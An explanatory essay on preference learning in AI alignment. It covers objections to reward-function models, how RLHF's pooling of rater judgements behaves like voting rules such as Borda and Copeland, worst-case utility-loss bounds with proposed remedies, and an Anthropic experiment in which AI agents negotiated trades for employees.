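*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that even a program that learned someone's preferences perfectly might pursue the wrong goal. The paper challenges four assumptions common in research on making AI systems act in line with human values: that people roughly maximise a reward function, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, that a system should serve one person by satisfying her preferences, and that it should serve many people by satisfying their combined preferences.

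They object that the softmax rule treats mistakes as random noise, although people make predictable ones, such as letting an option's description sway their choice. They recommend models in which people do as well as they can with limited time and attention. Such a model would exclude the woman who always does the opposite of what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that this approach can identify people's goals. They expect it to be extremely difficult in practice, and say it wrongly assumes that people have roughly the same goals as evolution.

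Another objection is that a single number can't represent options a person can't rank, such as Raz's careers in law and music. One alternative is to give each option a range and count one as better only if its whole range is above the other's. If law scores between 4 and 7 and music between 5 and 6, neither is better, even if a small pay rise moves law to between 4.1 and 7.1.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values. They propose modelling those values by learning what a person means by concepts such as health or fairness and how she uses them to decide. A reward function fitted to purchases might capture only that the poor buyer declined the medicine. A model of her reasons might capture that she cares about her health but has promised the money for her son's school fees, and it would then predict that she would accept a free dose.

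A defender of reward functions could reply that a program still has to learn these values from what people say and do, and that a model with more parts has more unknowns to estimate. The refusal, for example, fits both a woman who cares little about her health and one who cares a great deal about it but feels she owes more to her son. The objection is fair, but the model with more parts can use her explanation as evidence, unlike a model fitted only to purchases.

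Defenders can also point to successes such as Google Maps. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that learning a reward function can work for narrow tasks where people are willing to trade one value against another. Drivers routinely trade travel time against hills or scenery, but they may not be willing to trade a friend's health against money in the same way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that systems with a broader purpose should aim to meet standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. A hospital's system might then have to offer a scarce medicine to the patient with the greatest medical need, whatever anyone would pay. That would remove the rich buyer's advantage in this decision, though rich people may have more say in the negotiations.

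A standard can also override what a patient wants, as Nussbaum's list of capabilities can. The hospital could avoid this by setting the system to accept a refusal. But if the patient has to pay part of the cost, the system again has to infer whether she doesn't want the medicine or can't afford it.

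## Combining many people's feedback into one learned objective

A chatbot serves millions of people who want different things, so its developer can't learn from one person at a time. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which pools many people's judgements into a single reward function:

1. The chatbot writes two responses to the same request, and a human rater picks the better one.
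2. A program fits a reward model to many such comparisons. The model gives every response a score, and the scores predict which responses raters will pick.
3. The developer trains the chatbot to write responses with high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the chatbot it started as.

Raters don't pay to express their preferences, so a rich rater can't outbid a poor one. But if the developer wants to do the most good for users overall, the program still has to infer how much each response matters to each person and put those amounts on a common scale.

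### How pooling loses intensity

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry formula, which is the softmax rule for two options. A rater picks A over B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−βd)),

where d is how much more utility A gives her than B, and β is the precision of her choices. The program then fits one set of scores to everybody's choices, as if they all came from one person.

Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer A by 0.1 units of utility and 40 per cent prefer B by 1 unit. Average utility is 0.34 units higher with B.

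| Precision (β) | Majority picks A | Minority picks A | A's share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 27% | 42% |
| 10 | 73% | 0% | 44% |
| 50 | 99% | 0% | 60% |

B wins while choices are noisy, but A wins once β is above about 16, even though nobody's preferences have changed. When β is low, the chance of picking A is close to 1/2 + βd/4, so averaging people's choices is nearly the same as averaging their utilities. When β is high, each rater votes for the option she prefers. The program's only evidence of how strongly people feel is therefore how often they choose the option they like less.

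As with a single person, the comparisons can't show whether a rater has a strong preference or is just careful. If the majority had a precision of 50 and the minority a precision of 1, A would win 70 per cent of comparisons. Care gives a rater more influence here, much as a low marginal utility of money gives a buyer more weight in a market.

Raters can also pretend to be certain. With β at 1, the majority could raise A's share from 42 to 71 per cent by picking A every time. If the minority responded by always picking B, A's share would be 60 per cent and the choices would no longer show how strongly raters preferred one option to the other. Raters don't have to pay for exaggerating, as bidders at an auction may. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, also conclude that raters can have a reason to misreport their preferences.

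Noise doesn't always protect a minority. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a population in which 70 per cent gain 1 unit from an option and the rest lose much more. If the rest lose 10 and β is 1, the option wins 51 per cent of comparisons, though it lowers average utility by 2.3. It would still win if they lost 1,000. The paper says pooled training ignores the most certain raters, but its formula implies that their influence levels off, so a rater with a lot at stake counts for little more than one vote.

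### A voting rule inside the training

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with more than two options, the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, a measure named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda count here is the share of comparisons it would win against randomly drawn alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

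Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* why ranking responses by score gives the same order as ranking them by their actual share of wins. When the scores fit the data as well as possible, each response's predicted share of wins equals its actual share, and a higher score always means a higher predicted share.

A Borda count can favour a response that nobody likes much. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025), three groups of equal size compare summaries of different lengths.

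| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for the first group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Utility for the second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Utility for the third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Share of comparisons won (β = 1) | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

The medium summary wins by a tiny margin, though it has the lowest average utility. Halpern and colleagues warn that training hard on the scores can turn a small gap into a large change in what a chatbot writes. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that this may be one reason chatbots can sound like a "safe average", apart from any deliberate safety training.

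The ranking also depends on which responses the developer samples. Suppose two equally large groups get utilities of 6 and 3 from one response, 1 and 9 from a second, and 4 each from a third. The second response has the highest average utility. It also has the highest score if the third makes up 2 per cent of the sample, but at 4 per cent the first scores higher. More data wouldn't fix this. A chatbot that produces many paraphrases of one answer can also change the ranking, because each paraphrase is compared as a separate response.

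Shirali and colleagues found a similar reversal in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next car. They grouped people by political leaning and estimated how much each group favoured each answer. The Borda count ranked the third of the four answers highest, though it was no group's favourite, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons changed the Borda winner.

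Real reward models can do worse than a Borda count, because they score all responses with the same limited set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple model of this kind can rank one response below another even if every rater prefers the lower-ranked one.

Many developers also reduce the judgements on each pair to the majority's choice before fitting the scores. This produces a different voting rule, Copeland, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by majority. It also discards the noise in the judgements, which was evidence of how strong people's preferences were.

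Sometimes no single ranking can represent the majority's choices. One majority of raters may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, even if each rater is consistent. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), a 2025 result shows that such cycles become almost certain as the pool of raters grows, when their preferences can take any form. Raters who share most of their values may produce far fewer cycles.

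### How much average utility can be lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures the loss in utility by dividing the highest average utility a chatbot could provide by the average utility it does provide. The distortion of a training method is the largest value this ratio can take across all possible user preferences. The paper assumes that all utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that all users choose with the same precision β.

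In the example with A and B, suppose each person gets no utility from the option they like less. Average utility is then 0.06 with A and 0.4 with B, so a method that picks A has a ratio of 6.7.

If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For RLHF without the penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot, the distortion is at most the square of this number.

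| Precision (β) | Best possible guarantee | Upper limit for RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 50 | 25 | 625 |

The RLHF column gives an upper bound on the worst case, and the true value may be lower. But Gölz and colleagues show that when β is large, the worst case is at least about β, which is twice the best possible guarantee.

Their proof that some loss is unavoidable uses a small group with a lot at stake. Suppose 4.8 per cent of users gain 1 from one special response and nothing from the other responses. Everyone else gains 0.01 from each of the other responses and nothing from the special one. With β at 10, every comparison splits evenly, so the data can't show which response is special, even though that response provides five times as much average utility as any other.

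The penalty for moving away from the starting chatbot can greatly increase RLHF's distortion. Suppose raters mostly compare responses with a popular one that the starting chatbot almost never writes. The penalty keeps the trained chatbot from writing it often, so training has to choose among the other responses, which raters seldom compared with one another. In such cases, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the developer also chooses the pairs in certain correlated ways, the distortion has no upper bound.

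These bounds describe worst cases and don't show how much utility real chatbots lose. They also depend on the assumption that utilities lie between 0 and 1, which puts everyone on a common scale in advance and caps how much any one person can have at stake.

### Remedies and their costs

Nash learning from human feedback trains a chatbot without giving each response a single score. The developer looks for a chatbot whose responses would win, on average, at least half of their comparisons against those of any rival equally close to the starting chatbot. If the majority's choices form a cycle, the trained chatbot gives a mixture of responses. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, with or without the penalty. But it follows the majority when there are only two options, so it picks A over B when people's choices are near-certain.

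Aouad and colleagues propose the sign estimator, which changes only how the program penalises wrong predictions when it fits the scores. It ranks responses by average utility if people's tastes are symmetric, meaning that for every person whose utility is some amount above the average, someone else's is the same amount below it. In a simulation that didn't require symmetric tastes, with artificial raters modelled on real people, it disagreed with the population's average preferences 8 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for standard RLHF. However, tastes in the example with A and B are too asymmetric for the method, which also picks A when choices are near-certain. The method also needs a lot of data, because the guaranteed limit on its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving that limit takes eight times as many.

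*Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) lets developers choose the voting rule by changing the formula that training minimises. This makes the choice explicit, but a voting rule still can't measure what each voter has at stake.

Other researchers collect more information from each rater. Suppose A and B each win half of all comparisons. Everyone may be indifferent, or half the raters may strongly prefer A and the other half B. If raters compare the pair twice and their errors are independent, indifferent raters will repeat their first answer only half the time, while raters with strong preferences will nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain assumptions about how preferences vary, two comparisons per rater are enough to recover the full range of preferences in a population. In practice, this still depends on how noisy the answers are. With β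 at 50, the majority in the example would repeat their answers 99 per cent of the time and the minority practically always, so a developer would need very many raters to tell a preference of 0.1 from one of 1.

Developers could also record how long raters take to decide, which can indicate how strongly they feel. But a rater may also answer slowly because she is tired or reading in a second language.

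Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can make an approximate correction by linking pairs of comparisons by the same person. They also show that if every type of user rates every pair, the developer can find the best policy by training the chatbot directly, without a reward model, but only by discarding every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which requires more computing and storage.

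Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest giving each response a range of possible scores instead of a single score. The developer can tell from a wide range that raters disagree or that something missing from the data affects their choices. The developer still has to decide whose preferences should prevail.

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that the developer has already estimated each person's preferences and that utility depends linearly on known features of each option. The developer can then openly choose how much weight to give each person's welfare and maximise the weighted total, subject to a limit on how much any person or group may be harmed.

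They also study rules that give nobody a reason to lie. One such rule picks a person at random and follows her preferences. Nobody gains by exaggerating, because the rule ignores how strongly people say they feel. In the example, it would choose A 60 per cent of the time and give an average utility of 0.196, which is better than the 0.06 from always choosing A but less than half of the 0.4 from always choosing B.

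Even when each person's preferences are estimated separately, adding them up requires a common scale. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes each person's preferences by a list of weights, scales each list so that the squares of its weights add up to 1, and then averages the lists. It notes that one could instead make the weights themselves add up to 1.

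The choice of scaling can change who gets the heart. Suppose one person cares only about a patient's urgency, and another cares equally about urgency and expected survival. If each person's weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, a point of urgency is worth 2.4 points of survival in the average. If the weights themselves add up to 1, it is worth 3. A patient who is one point less urgent but scores 2.7 points higher on survival would get the heart under the first scaling but not the second. Like equal budgets of tokens, both scalings also remove any information about whether one person cares more than the other about the whole decision.

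### Where purchasing power can return

Even when no rater pays for extra influence, money can affect the result by determining who gives feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on ratings from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. Students whom the company never attracted as customers have no influence on the training. The customers prefer other information to details of the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps most users slightly but seriously harms students who need the grant to afford college.

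Paid raters may differ from users in other ways. Low wages for rating would tend to attract people who need the money, which could make raters poorer on average. Raters also don't always express their own wants. For one dataset, Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, told some raters to prefer helpful and honest responses and others to prefer responses that refused harmful requests. Comparisons like these partly reflect what the company wants.

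If a developer chose between versions of a chatbot by revenue, purchasing power would again affect the result more directly. As in the medicine auction, the developer could choose a feature that added little to a rich user's utility over one that added much more to a poor user's. If the developer instead maximised the time people spent with the chatbot, wealth would matter less, but people with little free time would have less influence, and a habit someone wanted to break would count as a benefit.

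The Pell Grant example shows how such a bias could arise, but it is hypothetical and doesn't measure one. In their work on distortion, Gölz and colleagues give users utilities but no incomes, so their results can't show whether poorer people lose more than richer people when a developer pools feedback.

### What consumers will pay AI to do

Some people expect markets to have more influence over AI than any method of combining feedback. They argue that if developers learn to make AI systems do what people want, people will mostly use those systems to increase their own consumption. Households spend most of their money on themselves, their families and their friends, and only a small share on charity. An AI that worked for humanity as a whole would be hard to sell, just as few employers would hire a worker who served everyone except the employer.

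This is a reasonable prediction about products people buy for themselves. People today are far richer than their ancestors but don't clearly give away a larger share of what they have, which weakens the objection that people may run out of selfish wants as they become much richer and then spend more on moral aims. A better objection is that people also want things they can't buy alone. Someone who wouldn't pay for a less selfish AI might vote for a law that made everyone's AI less selfish, just as someone who drives to work may vote for cleaner air. Governments and large companies also buy AI systems, and their aims may differ from consumers' aims.

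Even if the prediction is right, AI might not serve people's preferences equally, because developers would earn more by serving people who can pay more.

### When AI agents do the bargaining

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested what happens when AI agents trade on people's behalf. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and at what prices. Each person's agent got a $100 budget, then posted offers and haggled without consulting anyone. In the version of the market that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods.

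The researchers ran the market four times with the same people. In two runs, everyone's agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. People with Opus completed about two more deals on average. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were sizeable given the median price of $12, but they may be somewhat overestimated, because the researchers could compare prices only for completed deals and Opus may also have found better opportunities.

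The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 was fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest difference in satisfaction. The participants were also volunteers from one AI company, trading things they could easily do without.

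Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference to prices, so a participant with a weaker agent couldn't easily make up for it with better instructions. If better agents cost more, richer people could get better prices even in a market where everyone had the same budget.

The equal budgets didn't remove the effect of wealth from these trades either. Participants received their unspent budget as a gift card, so a dollar saved was still worth more to someone with less money.

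The prices also reflected negotiating skill. In one case, the same seller's broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling and $38 when Haiku was. If both agents respected their owners' limits, the seller's minimum was at most $38 and the buyer's maximum was at least $65, so any price in between would have suited both. A program that treated each sale price as the buyer's valuation would estimate that he valued the bike much more in one run than in the other, even though only the seller's agent had changed.
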